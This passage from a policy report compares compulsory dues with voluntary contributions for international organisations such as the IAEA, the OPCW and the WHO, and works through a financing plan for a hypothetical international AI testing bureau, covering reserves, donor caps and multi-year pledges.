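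In June Grossi warned the Board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members had not paid by then, including those with the largest assessments, according to the EU (2026). How much the late members owe matters much more than how many there are, because the 90 smallest payers together owe less than 1 percent of the dues. If the United States and China had paid nothing for 2026 and everyone else had paid on 1 January, the money would have run out in late July, assuming even spending through the year. Grossi's date was about three weeks later, so the agency presumably had other cash or had received part of what the two owed.

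The agency stayed open past mid-August, and members met in Vienna in September for the General Conference. Carlson and Tilemann wrote that month that the crisis was continuing and that the United States and China had increasingly failed to pay on time. They did not say which payments had kept the agency open. It is unclear how much members paid over the summer and autumn, or whether the agency was still short of cash in November and December.

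Late payment disrupts the agency's work even when the money eventually comes. Carlson and Tilemann note that the agency has to reschedule or drop activities. They also point out that Japan, South Korea and Australia pay in full and on time, and that the two largest payers take advantage of this. Until it pays, a late payer is in much the same position as a state that gives nothing to a voluntary fund, because other members' money keeps the agency running.

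### Two other bodies short of money in November 2026

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that states destroy their chemical weapons, is a useful comparison with the Nuclear Security Fund because its members finance it through dues. On 23 November 2026, its Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that it was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget. According to Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, the shortfall was largely due to missing American payments.

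The United States had paid only about 20 percent of its 2026 OPCW dues by mid-October, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Prime's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026). If its share is close to the 22 percent it owes at the UN, it still owes about €15 million, or 70 percent of the gap. Other members would then account for the remaining €6 million or so, which would have been manageable on its own.

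Dallafior ordered a pause in operations from 1 December so that the organisation could take stock and revise its plans for 2027. She said that without the missing dues, it had to stop planned work or risk failing to meet its financial obligations (Sputnik, *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作*, 2026). But a pause so late in the year could save little. Even stopping all spending in December, including salaries, would have saved about €7 million, a third of the missing dues.

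The pause also came at a bad time for the OPCW's work in Syria, where it may have to stop destroying banned munitions. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) describes the important progress the new government has made in clearing up the chemical weapons programme it inherited after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. A verification body cannot easily delay this work, because the government that gives access this year may not be in power next year.

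The OPCW's troubles show a risk of compulsory dues. An organisation that expects members to pay in full hires staff and schedules inspections for the whole budget, and discovers the shortfall when much of the money is already spent or committed. The Nuclear Security Fund usually receives money before committing it. According to GAO's 2005 audit, the IAEA could not spend a donation until it arrived, so if a donation did not come, the work it would have funded did not start.

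The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments and relies on their voluntary contributions, also faced a funding shortage that month. It needs far less money than an inspectorate because the scientists who write its reports are unpaid. Yet scientists working on the next reports warned of a funding crunch in an open letter and raised concerns about the timetable, according to *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026). Because contributions are voluntary, the panel has no debt to collect if governments stop paying.

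These two cases show that compulsory dues alone do not protect an organisation when a large funder refuses to pay. They do not show whether dues are safer than voluntary contributions, because both bodies depend on many of the same governments and ran short of money in the same month.

### The World Health Organization's move towards dues

The World Health Organization (WHO) has gone further than the IAEA in trying to replace earmarked contributions with dues. By 2020–2021, dues covered only about 16 percent of its budget, and most of the rest came from governments and foundations that chose what to support. Under this arrangement, the WHO wrote more than eight donor reports a day in 2016.

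In May 2022, WHO's members agreed to raise their dues in steps, reaching half of the 2022–2023 base budget by 2030–2031 at the latest. The base budget covers WHO's regular programmes and excludes most emergency work. Because the target is tied to a past budget, WHO cannot meet it simply by losing donors and shrinking, even though dues would then make up a larger share of its budget. But inflation will reduce what the target amount can buy by 2031.

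WHO's members took the first step in their plan to raise dues with a 20 percent increase for 2024–2025, and they approved another 20 percent for 2026–2027. Pharmaceutical Technology puts the second increase at $90 million a year. This is the best evidence that governments will sometimes raise dues sharply, despite the zero-growth policy that has limited the IAEA's budget. But WHO's members agreed to their plan only after a pandemic, and the IAEA's members have agreed to no comparable plan.

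The United States announced in January 2025 that it would leave WHO, and it left a year later. WHO lost American voluntary contributions as well as dues, and members cut the proposed 2026–2027 budget from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion.

The second increase probably did not make up for the lost dues. The United States had been paying at the UN's ceiling of 22 percent. When a member of that size leaves, the others must pay 28 percent more to restore the total (1 ÷ 0.78 = 1.28). If they pay 20 percent more, the organisation's assured income from dues still falls by 6 percent (0.78 × 1.2 = 0.94).

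The reform still helped. Without the increase, dues would have fallen by 22 percent instead of 6 percent, and WHO would have relied even more on donors' choices about what to keep. Dues did not stop the largest payer from leaving, but they gave the remaining members an agreed way to share part of the loss.

### Comparing the two sources

| | Voluntary contributions | Dues |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at the start | Money within months: the fund received $3.4 million by August 2002 | Must wait for the next budget, and for a two-thirds majority |
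| Control | Donors choose the work, within a plan the Board approves | Members decide together, but a large payer can hold money back |
| Fairness | A few states pay and most give nothing | Shares follow income, but some states pay late |
| Size | No ceiling, and no minimum | Limited by what members will accept, now zero nominal growth at the IAEA |
| Predictability | Amount and timing both uncertain | Amount known in advance, timing uncertain |
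| A large payer refuses | The money is gone unless others choose to give more | The debt remains, but the agency may run out of cash before it can collect |

Governments can exert control through compulsory dues as well as voluntary contributions, so the two differ less in this respect than they appear to. A government can attach conditions to a voluntary contribution to decide how the agency uses it, or withhold dues to put pressure on the whole programme, including the parts other members want most. The United States has openly used its UN dues this way, demanding sweeping reforms in exchange for its continued support. Carlson and Tilemann call the delayed payments to the IAEA bullying and warn that they could influence the agency's priorities. But they do not show that either large payer has demanded anything from the IAEA in return for paying, and slow budget procedures at home could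 also explain some late payments.

Withholding dues, though, gives a member less control over how the agency spends its money than a voluntary contribution does. A donor can give money only for conferences on computer security, for example. A member that withholds dues because it wants the IAEA to do less on nuclear security cannot be sure that this work will be cut, because the Secretariat decides how to spend the money it receives. Dues therefore leave the agency better able to protect the work it considers most urgent.

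The legal claim also has some financial value. In August 2026 the American government told Congress that it planned to pay the UN $850 million (Amiri and Lee, 2026, *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes*). Of this, $725 million was for the regular budget, to which it owed more than $2 billion, and the rest was for peacekeeping. The UN had recorded these sums as debts, so the United States still had a bill to pay when it became more willing. By contrast, when Congress cancelled $437 million of voluntary funding for international organisations in July 2025, none of them could claim it as a debt.

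But an organisation cannot pay salaries with dues it has not received. In early 2026 the UN's Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned of "imminent financial collapse", and the United States then made a single payment of $160 million. It promised a larger payment six months later.

Badly designed rules can make arrears more damaging. The UN used to return unspent money to its members even when it had underspent only because other members had not paid, so it had to give back cash it did not have. At the end of June 2026, the General Assembly barred members from demanding such refunds before they pay their own dues, The Manila Times (2026) reported. Guterres had asked for this change since early in his term, which began in 2017.

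An agency can also borrow to raise cash while members owe it dues. The IAEA's Statute allows the Board to borrow under rules that the General Conference approves, but members are not liable for the loans. A lender would have to trust that the late payers will eventually pay, because it could not make the other members cover the loss.

Dues are clearly fairer than the fund. Every member contributes something, and a poor country's bill is small enough that it can afford to take part. The advantage shrinks when large payers are late, but other members still do not have to cover their share unless the late payers leave or members change the scale. A voluntary fund has no agreed shares, so nobody can say that a rich country has failed to pay its part.

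### Whether dues would have protected nuclear security

The cash shortage of 2026 allows a rough test of the proposal to fund nuclear security from dues. The programme needs €50.3 million in that year's budget, of which dues are supposed to provide €7.3 million. If a third of dues failed to arrive on time and the agency spread the loss evenly across its programmes, nuclear security would be short by €2.4 million. If dues paid for the whole programme, the shortfall would be almost €17 million.

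The agency would probably not spread the loss evenly. It is legally obliged to carry out safeguards inspections, whereas it helps states with security on request and as resources allow. A Director General would have good reason to protect the inspections first, so a security programme financed entirely by dues could lose more than its share.

Donors' conditions greatly limit the fund in normal times but may give it some protection in a cash crisis. Money a government gives for training at Seibersdorf is hard to divert to salaries in the safeguards department. The protection is incomplete because staff and services paid for by dues also support the donors' projects. Donors can also waive their conditions, as the United States may have done in 2023 when it let the agency use money creatively.

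Dues look better when the comparison covers several years. If donors give as much in 2026 as they did on average in 2023 and 2024, the fund will be about €9 million short, and no government owes that difference. Governments usually pay late dues eventually, so a €17 million shortfall in one year could mostly be a delay, if the agency had enough cash to wait.

Dues would also remove the mismatch between voluntary contributions and needs, even if some dues were paid late. But how much this helps depends on how much members are willing to pay. If they moved security onto dues but kept the budget frozen, the agency would have to take €43 million from other programmes or do much less security work. The G-77 foresaw this in 2002, when the limit on the budget was less strict than it is now. WHO's members showed that governments can agree to pay more, but they committed to a schedule first and raised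 dues in steps.

The case for dues is strongest for recurring costs that few donors want to pay, such as permanent staff, and weakest for equipment or a new building. Combining dues with voluntary contributions spreads the risk of losing funding only if the two depend on different countries. The United States pays the largest share of the IAEA's dues and has also been a leading voluntary contributor. If it stopped paying both, the agency would lose a quarter of its dues and a large part of its voluntary income at once.

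## What an international AI safety body would pay for, and who pays now

The right mix of income for an international AI safety body depends on its work, because dues are better suited to paying permanent staff than to buying equipment or a new building. Governments and researchers have proposed at least five tasks for such a body: assessing the science, testing models, investigating incidents, inspecting companies under an agreement, and helping states with little expertise.

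### Which tasks need permanent staff

Scientific assessment needs few permanent staff, because scientists can write the reports part-time, as they do for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, if a small secretariat organises the work. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which gives governments a shared account of the evidence. The panel first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, covering seven areas from economics to child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it, so a year without money could do more harm than in a slower-moving field.

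Testing needs people who are always available, because companies decide when to release a model. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory tests before release and enough access for outside experts to judge the risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that they also asked UN members to consider a new body to set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI passes agreed thresholds. Such a body might only check tests that others had run, which would take far fewer staff than testing every model itself.

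A donor can fund the design of tests for AI models as a one-off project. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from New York University's research centre CIC, proposes a common framework for evaluating the most capable models. Someone would have to keep that framework up to date, and donors may find this less attractive to fund than the first version.

To handle incidents, a body needs a small permanent team and a reserve. The 21 countries want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" for its 2027 G20 presidency would also call for incident reporting, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). A few people can collect reports, but a serious investigation might need dozens of specialists at short notice, and nobody can know when to budget for one. If the body had to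 find a donor after each incident, evidence could be lost before the money arrived.

Inspection depends most on permanent staff. A group of AI experts has called for an international agreement on "red lines", things that no AI system or user should be allowed to do. The agreement would include a list of prohibitions, verification that can be audited, and an independent body to oversee it, according to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*. States would probably accept inspections only if they trusted that other states were being inspected too. If inspections stopped for lack of money, each state would have reason to suspect that others were breaking the agreement in the meantime.

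Help for states with little expertise can mostly run as projects, such as courses, expert visits and access to computing power. A year without funding would delay this help but would not break an agreement. The Nuclear Security Fund pays for much the same work, so its record is most relevant here. Inspections of AI companies would be closer to nuclear safeguards, which member states fund mainly through their dues.

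### Who pays for international work now

Five existing efforts cover parts of these tasks. Their finances are public to very different degrees.

| Work | Who pays | Sum and term | Conditions | Likeness to the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | 16 public, corporate and philanthropic backers | Over £27 million, first round of grants | Research on alignment only | Voluntary, with one large known donor |
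| World AI Cooperation Organization | Members' dues, gifts and project income | Dues not yet set, no end date | Council must approve gifts | Partly: one state dominates, but dues are compulsory |
| UN scientific panel | Unclear | No budget has emerged | Unclear | Cannot be judged |
| International AI Safety Report | Britain provides the secretariat | No total has emerged | Unclear | Voluntary, and dependent on one government |
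| Network of government AI institutes | Each government pays for its own institute | No joint total has emerged | Set by each government | Voluntary, with no common pool |

The Alignment Project has published the most about its funding. It gives grants for research on making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, runs the programme. The institute launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million and later announced another £12 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and the first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*.

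OpenAI therefore supplied about 21 percent of the total and apparently almost half of the new money. The other backers include public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, several philanthropic funds, and three more technology companies: Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The amounts they each gave have not been made public. Depending on how the other 15 backers split the rest, the project could be as diversified as a fund with anywhere from 1.5 equal donors, if one backer gave nearly all of it, to 12, if they all gave the same amount. Outsiders can't work this out for the Nuclear Security Fund either, because its recent reports list donors without amounts.

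Conditions on the money seem looser than at the IAEA. All of it must go to alignment research, but donors do not appear to choose the projects. The institute oversees selection, and OpenAI said its gift would not influence the choice, according to Particle News' *OpenAI and Microsoft back UK Alignment Project*. An expert board including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser advises the project, Computer Weekly reports. These arrangements offer some protection, but a company that might give again could still influence the organisers without asking for anything.

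The project's first round awarded over £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute. That is roughly all the money its backers had announced, so the project has no visible reserve, and a second round, due to open in summer 2026, would have needed new money. Grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. This suits a research team with a defined question but not a permanent inspectorate, whose staff would depend on backers funding each new round.

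China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the only one of the five with a treaty that provides for dues. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more soon joined, most of them in Asia and Africa. WAICO gives priority to training and to better access to AI for developing countries, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The agreement also covers AI risks, but WAICO's stated functions are closer to technical cooperation than to inspection.

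Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, describes the agreement's funding rules. Members pay yearly contributions on a scale that starts from the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The union has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. WAICO may also consider a member's level of development and capacity to pay. It can accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals if its Council of members approves and the gift does not distort its purposes. It may also earn income from joint projects.

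The choice of scale will affect how far WAICO depends on China. On the UN scale, China would owe more than 40 percent of the dues, because WAICO's members do not include the United States, Japan, Canada or the EU countries, which together pay over half of the UN's dues. Postal classes could lower China's share by narrowing the gap between the largest and smallest dues, but poorer members would then pay more.

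The first few members to ratify may settle this question. China ratified first, in November 2026, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). It was then one of 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and until then nobody owes WAICO anything. With only three members, two would be enough for a meeting, and Magliveras warns that one vote could then carry a decision. That would require the other member present to abstain. Even so, two or three governments could adopt the financial regulations before most of the founders had a vote.

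China is already offering help directly. President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Analysts at CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, think WAICO looks mostly like a way to group work that China already does with individual countries. If they are right, members' dues may pay for little more than a secretariat while China chooses and finances the activities. WAICO would then depend on donor money, as the Nuclear Security Fund does, despite its compulsory dues.

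Less is known about how the UN panel is funded. Relying on the UN's regular budget would expose it to the late payments that pushed the UN towards collapse in early 2026, and if it relies on gifts, it needs to protect its independence from donors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible assessments, while governments need assessments that consider political realities.

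Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. This does not mean that those donors pay for the panel, but it suggests that publishing a list of the panel's own funders would not be enough, because its members' other sources of income can also create conflicts.

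The International AI Safety Report is a scientific review separate from the UN panel, though Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. Britain provides the report's secretariat, so the British government could leave it without the staff who organise it, however many countries support it in principle. In the international network of government AI institutes, which began in 2024, each government can keep paying its own staff if another leaves, but nobody has to replace the lost expertise. The network also has no shared fund to pay for testing models on behalf of countries without an institute.

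### What the proposals say about money

Many proposals for an international body take the IAEA as their model. In September 2026, a candidate for UN Secretary-General called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, considers an IAEA for AI unlikely because the spread of the technology is hard to control (Lenta.ru, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026). This is a serious objection to inspection, since copying software is far easier than making plutonium. It matters less for scientific assessment or testing models that companies submit voluntarily.

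The IAEA funds most of its inspections from dues and most of its security work from donations, so its example does not settle how to pay for an AI safety body. Some proposals leave the question open. Gizmodo reported that the experts who called for red lines specified only three elements of an agreement and left the details to governments. The three elements included an independent inspectorate but not a way to finance it.

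Other plans would reduce the cost of an international body by leaving most of the checking to national authorities. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which came out of a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposes that developers show their own governments that their systems will not cross red lines. An international body would coordinate at first, and states would go further later. National budgets would then pay for most of the testing. Poorer members would pay less, but without its own testers the international body would have to trust the authorities of the countries where the companies are based.

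The UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary" ways to finance AI training and other capacity-building in poorer countries, and he presented options in *人工智能能力建设的创新自愿筹资备选方案* (2025). The report also took account of an earlier proposal for a global AI fund. By asking only for voluntary options, the Assembly left out dues from the start, much as the IAEA's Board did in 2002.

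Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want to open a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order on the subject failed to win enough support within the administration.

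The plan is modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms and gets most of its money from fees on those firms. A government agency supervises FINRA and can overrule it. The new authority would have no such supervisor, and its enforcement powers are still undecided. Without enforcement powers, a company that disliked a finding might be able to stop paying or leave.

WAICO's agreement is much more specific about income than any of these plans. Members must pay dues, and WAICO can also accept gifts, though members have a veto over gifts that would distort its work. The provisions that Magliveras describes do not limit how much one donor may give.

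### When the largest payers host the companies

The IAEA's two largest contributors, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige them to admit inspectors. They therefore pay mostly for inspections of other countries. The nuclear security programme is even easier for donors to accept, because the agency goes only where a government invites it.

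An AI body that examined the leading companies would reverse this, since most of them are based in those same two countries. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the United States set out to persuade the other G20 countries not to create any new institutions for AI. A government that paid voluntarily could withdraw its money just before an unwelcome report on one of its companies, without breaking any promise. Voluntary money from host governments is therefore a greater risk to an AI inspectorate than to nuclear security.

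If host governments fund an inspectorate, they can object to inspections by withdrawing their money, which is easier than openly refusing access. The counterargument is that access matters more than money, because a government that wants to protect a company can refuse to let inspectors in whether or not it has paid. Host governments also have a reason to keep paying, since the American and Chinese governments would each like to know what the other country's companies are building. That could keep an inspectorate going for some time, but wanting a rival inspected doesn't give either government a reason to want inspection itself.

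Dues would reduce this danger but not remove it. In October 2026 the United States still owed the chemical weapons organisation most of its dues for that year, so a host could put pressure on an AI body by paying late. The body would need enough income from other countries, or a large enough reserve, to finish an examination that a host wanted to stop.

### When only a few states have the companies

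Nuclear and radioactive material is found across most of the world, in hospitals and factories as well as reactors, so many governments have a direct use for the IAEA's help. But only a few countries host the leading AI developers. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the September statement. On the IAEA's scale, the United States, China and Japan alone would owe just over half of the dues. If the signatories founded a body without those six countries, it would lack most of the money that an ordinary scale would raise.

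Such a body could still be affordable. The IAEA's whole security programme costs €50.3 million in 2026, or about €2.4 million each if 21 payers split it equally. Germany, Canada and Australia could pay more so that smaller signatories paid less. Testing the most capable models might cost more because of the computers and specialists it needs, but a coalition of middle-sized countries could finance a serious start.

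Having few host states also makes it easier to reach an agreement, which is the best argument that concentrated funding is less dangerous for AI. Olson and Zeckhauser's theory suggests that states with enough at stake may pay without waiting for the rest. Two governments that feared each other's AI might agree on a budget faster than 180 could, but they might also agree on what not to examine. Concentrated funding is therefore more dangerous if it comes from the hosts and less dangerous if it comes from other states, which have no leading company to protect. Non-hosts can pay for assessment, training and tests of publicly available models, but their money cannot buy access to unreleased models.

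### When companies could pay the whole bill

Companies have given the Nuclear Security Fund little, but AI companies could give an international AI safety body far more. Magliveras puts investment in AI at many hundreds of billions of dollars. Even 0.1 percent of $100 billion would be $100 million, well above what the IAEA's entire security programme costs each year.

A company that paid for most of an AI body's budget could damage it without making any demands, because staff would know they might lose their jobs over a harsh finding. Gifts of computing power carry the same risk, because a body that ran its tests on a developer's computers would depend on the developer for continued access. The Alignment Project has taken money from companies but faces less of this problem, because it funds research and does not decide whether its donors' models are safe enough to release. Voluntary money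 from companies is therefore more dangerous for AI testing than it has been for nuclear security, and safeguards that work for research grants may not work for inspections.

Company funding has precedents, since regulated firms pay for their supervisors in many industries. The public may also think it fair for those who create a risk to pay for controlling it. But governments can make such payments compulsory and set the rates, so that a firm cannot pay less because it dislikes a decision. A similar levy would give an international AI body income that did not depend on the goodwill of finance ministries. Only the governments that host the companies could easily collect it, so the levy would need their support and would protect the body less from them than from the companies.

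### When AI changes faster than the plan

The IAEA plans its security work in four-year cycles, which suits fences, laws and radioactive sources because they change slowly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time skilled people take, that the model completes in 50% of attempts. It has found that AI time horizons double in a matter of months.

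Suppose, for the sake of a calculation, that they double every 3.6 months. They would then grow as follows:

- over one year: 2^(12 ÷ 3.6) = about 10 times
- over a two-year budget: about 100 times
- over a four-year plan: about 10,000 times

Even one year of growth at the assumed rate would be enough to disrupt a budget. The IAEA consulted members for about six months before the Board approved its 2022–2025 plan, and AI time horizons would triple in that time at this rate. The rate may not last four years, however, and a model with a horizon ten times longer is not necessarily ten times more dangerous.

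Tightly earmarked money is riskier when the field moves as fast as AI. Canada's latest gift to the Nuclear Security Fund is earmarked for three activities over 28 months. A similar gift to an AI body might be earmarked for a test that the best models could pass easily long before the money ran out. The staff would then have to keep running the test or ask the donor for permission to do something more useful. Irregular income is also more harmful, because a body that loses its testers for a year has to rebuild its methods as well as its staff.

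The strongest argument for voluntary contributions is that they arrive quickly. The Nuclear Security Fund received its first money sooner than higher dues could have provided it. If an AI body waited for every member to agree on a scale of dues, it might start work with tests for models no longer in use. Early voluntary contributions would reduce that risk, provided donors gave them for a broad purpose, such as testing the most capable models, and let staff choose the tests. Long-term agreements with such broad terms could also fund permanent posts, since the body would still need testers after their first tests became obsolete.

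## Drafting a financing plan for an AI safety body

Founders who accept early donations to start testing still need rules for later years. Other international bodies have written versions of most of these rules, usually after a donor left or a member stopped paying.

This section uses an invented organisation, the International AI Testing Bureau, to show what each rule would do. The Bureau spends €60 million a year, about a fifth more than the IAEA plans to spend on nuclear security in 2026. Permanent tasks cost €36 million of this, or €3 million a month, and projects cost the other €24 million, or €2 million a month.

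### Separating permanent tasks from projects

The founders can sort the bureau's work by asking how a year without money would affect each task. On this basis, the permanent tasks are testing new models, handling incident reports and running a small secretariat. Projects include courses, expert visits, extra equipment and the design of new tests.

The founders could instead pay for staff from dues and everything else from donations. This would simplify the accounting, but testers could be left without the computers they need if donations fell short. The IAEA divides funding by activity. According to Mayhew and Kirsten, it must pay for safeguards inspections from the regular budget, but donors may pay for training and for research on inspection technology. Under *The Financial Regulations of the Agency* (2016), the IAEA's Director General can also commit money from future years to continuing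 administrative needs in programmes financed by dues. For donor-funded work outside technical cooperation, such a commitment needs a specific decision by the Board.

Wherever the line between permanent work and projects is drawn, heads of units will want to call their work permanent to get steadier money, and members who want lower dues will want to call it a project. The bureau's board could review the list every two years. A project that reaches its third renewal with the same staff doing the same job is probably a permanent task. If the permanent share keeps growing, the board is probably classifying projects as permanent work.

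### Choosing a source for each part

Members could fund the bureau entirely with gifts, entirely with dues, or with dues for permanent tasks and gifts for projects. Drafters can compare these arrangements by estimating how long the bureau would last under each if its largest payers stopped paying.

| Arrangement | What goes wrong | Money available | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All voluntary, reserve fully flexible | Donor of half the income leaves | €120 million to cover a loss of €2.5 million a month | 48 months |
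| All voluntary, 9% of the reserve flexible | Donor of half the income leaves | €10.8 million to cover the same loss | About 4 months |
| All dues, no reserve | Payers of 45% pay nothing | €33 million for costs of €5 million a month | 6.6 months |
| Dues for permanent tasks, no reserve | Payers of 45% pay nothing | €19.8 million for costs of €3 million a month | 6.6 months |
| Dues for permanent tasks, flexible reserve of €18 million | Payers of 45% pay nothing | €37.8 million for the same costs | 12.6 months |

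The all-voluntary bureau starts with two years' spending in reserve, as the Nuclear Security Fund had in 2025. The 9 percent figure is the share of the fund's 2024 contributions that was flexible. Applying that share to the reserve is a guess, because the reserve also holds contributions from earlier years.

The drop from 48 months to four depends on the assumption that the bureau cannot move tied reserves to other work. The IAEA's regulations support this, because they let the Director General spend a gift only for the purpose the donor gave it for. In practice the loss would be less abrupt, because tied money would keep paying for its own projects and some donors would waive their conditions if asked. But donors could also refuse, so a financing plan shouldn't count on waivers.

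In the cases with dues, two payers owe 45 percent between them, as the United States and China do at the IAEA. Everyone else pays in full on 1 January, and the bureau spends evenly through the year. If dues are the only funding, the money runs out around 19 July if neither of the two has paid by then.

Using dues only for permanent tasks doesn't change the date when the money runs out, because income and costs shrink in the same proportion. Without a reserve, a body of any size can operate for twelve months multiplied by the share of its dues that arrives.

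The split can even leave permanent tasks worse off. A bureau financed wholly by dues could cancel its projects and spend all €33 million on permanent tasks, which would keep them going for 11 months. But it would have to know on 1 January that the two payers would refuse. If it found out at the end of June, it would have €3 million left, enough for one more month of permanent work.

A flexible reserve protects permanent work. Splitting the sources is not enough by itself, but it makes the reserve cheaper. Six months' cover costs €18 million for the permanent tasks alone, compared with €30 million for the whole bureau.

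If the founders choose the split, they need a rule to stop members from undoing it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, has one. The ITU's *Financial Regulations and Financial Rules* (2025) forbid using voluntary contributions in place of ordinary budget revenue, apart from money that covers the overheads of technical cooperation projects. This prevents members from cutting their dues when a donor offers money. An absolute ban would also stop a donor from rescuing the testing team in a crisis, so the bureau might allow unconditional gifts for permanent work, for one year at a time. Needing such gifts two years in a row would mean that dues were too low.

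### Limiting any payer's share

A cap on dues reduces the damage when a large payer refuses to pay, and probably reduces that payer's influence too. Suppose the bureau capped each of its two largest payers at 15 percent of the budget, which would cut their joint share from 45 to 30 percent. If both withheld their dues and the bureau had no reserve, its money would last 8.4 months instead of 6.6. The cap would also raise the other members' combined dues from €19.8 million to €25.2 million, an increase of 27 percent.

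An extra €5.4 million a year is a lot for members to pay for less than two months. If they put that money into a reserve instead, they would fill it in three years and four months, and it would then cover six months. The bureau would do better to keep a ceiling near the 22 or 25 percent that the UN and the IAEA use and put its political effort into the reserve.

There is a stronger case for limiting gifts, because a donor that leaves owes nothing. A limit need not turn money away if it applies only to work that has to continue. Suppose the limit is a quarter of the project budget, or €6 million, and a government offers €15 million. The bureau could use €6 million for courses and expert visits and ask the donor to put the other €9 million into the reserve, which would then be half full. It could also spend the excess on equipment with a known price. A donor that insists on funding more recurring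 work than the limit allows will sometimes take its money elsewhere, and the bureau should accept that loss because it could not replace the donor later.

The limit on any one donor's contribution should be a share of the approved budget, not of the money received. If four donors each gave a quarter and one left, the other three would each supply a third of what remained. They could then exceed a limit based on income even though they were giving the same amount as before.

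Matching rules can also keep payers in balance, but they can magnify the loss when one payer withholds money. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which oversees the rules against drugs in sport, gets half its funding from governments and half from the Olympic movement, according to Pells's *WADA weighing a rule to bar Trump and U.S. officials* (2026). The Olympic movement matches what governments pay, so a government that refuses to pay can cost WADA twice its dues. The United States withheld about $4.0 million in 2026, according to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026). If the Olympic movement had withheld the same amount, the two losses together would have been about 15 percent of WADA's budget that year.

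Repeated exceptions for one donor would show that the bureau's limit had stopped working, as would gifts from ministries and companies of the same country that together exceed it.

### Keeping a minimum of flexible money

Requiring donors to leave a share of each gift flexible is clearer than setting a target across all gifts, because no single donor would be responsible for meeting an overall target. If the share were a quarter, the bureau would get €6 million a year in flexible money from its €24 million of annual gifts and could fill the reserve in three years. At 9 percent, it would get about €2.2 million a year and need more than eight years.

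Some donors might give less because of the rule, and some may be unable to comply under their own laws. Even if the rule reduced gifts by a tenth, the bureau would have €5.4 million in flexible money, two and a half times as much as at 9 percent. The founders could exempt donors whose laws forbid compliance, provided those donors name the law.

A milder option is to change the default rule for cases an agreement doesn't cover. When an ITU project ends with money left over, the Secretary-General may use the money for other purposes unless the agreement forbids it. An AI body's standard agreement could apply the same rule when a test becomes obsolete, so that staff could spend the remaining money on new tests without asking the donor.

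The bureau should also be able to refuse some conditions. The IAEA's Director General can accept a conditional gift without going to the Board if it passes four tests. The gift must fit easily into work the agency's governing bodies have already authorised, and it must not commit the agency to spending money it lacks. The conditions must not stop the project from running efficiently, and they must be consistent with the Statute. A gift can pass all four tests and still pay for the least urgent work in the plan. A fifth test would be whether more important work in the same area lacked money. If it did, the AI safety body's board would decide whether to accept the gift.

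The founders also need to fix the total against which the flexible share is measured, because a body that could change the measure each year could pick the one that gave the result it wanted. For the Nuclear Security Fund in 2024, one set of figures implies that contributions rose by about €18 million, while the IAEA's accounts record a fall of €4.2 million.

The board should check whether highly ranked tests remain unfunded while tied balances grow, because a rising flexible share would not prove that the rule was working.

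### Asking for pledges that last several years

The bureau could ask donors to pledge for four years and pay each year's instalment before the year begins. It could then hire people for a whole project and spend less time fundraising. Some governments can't promise money that their parliaments haven't approved. The bureau can still take one-year gifts from them, as long as it spends the money only on work and contracts that end within the year.

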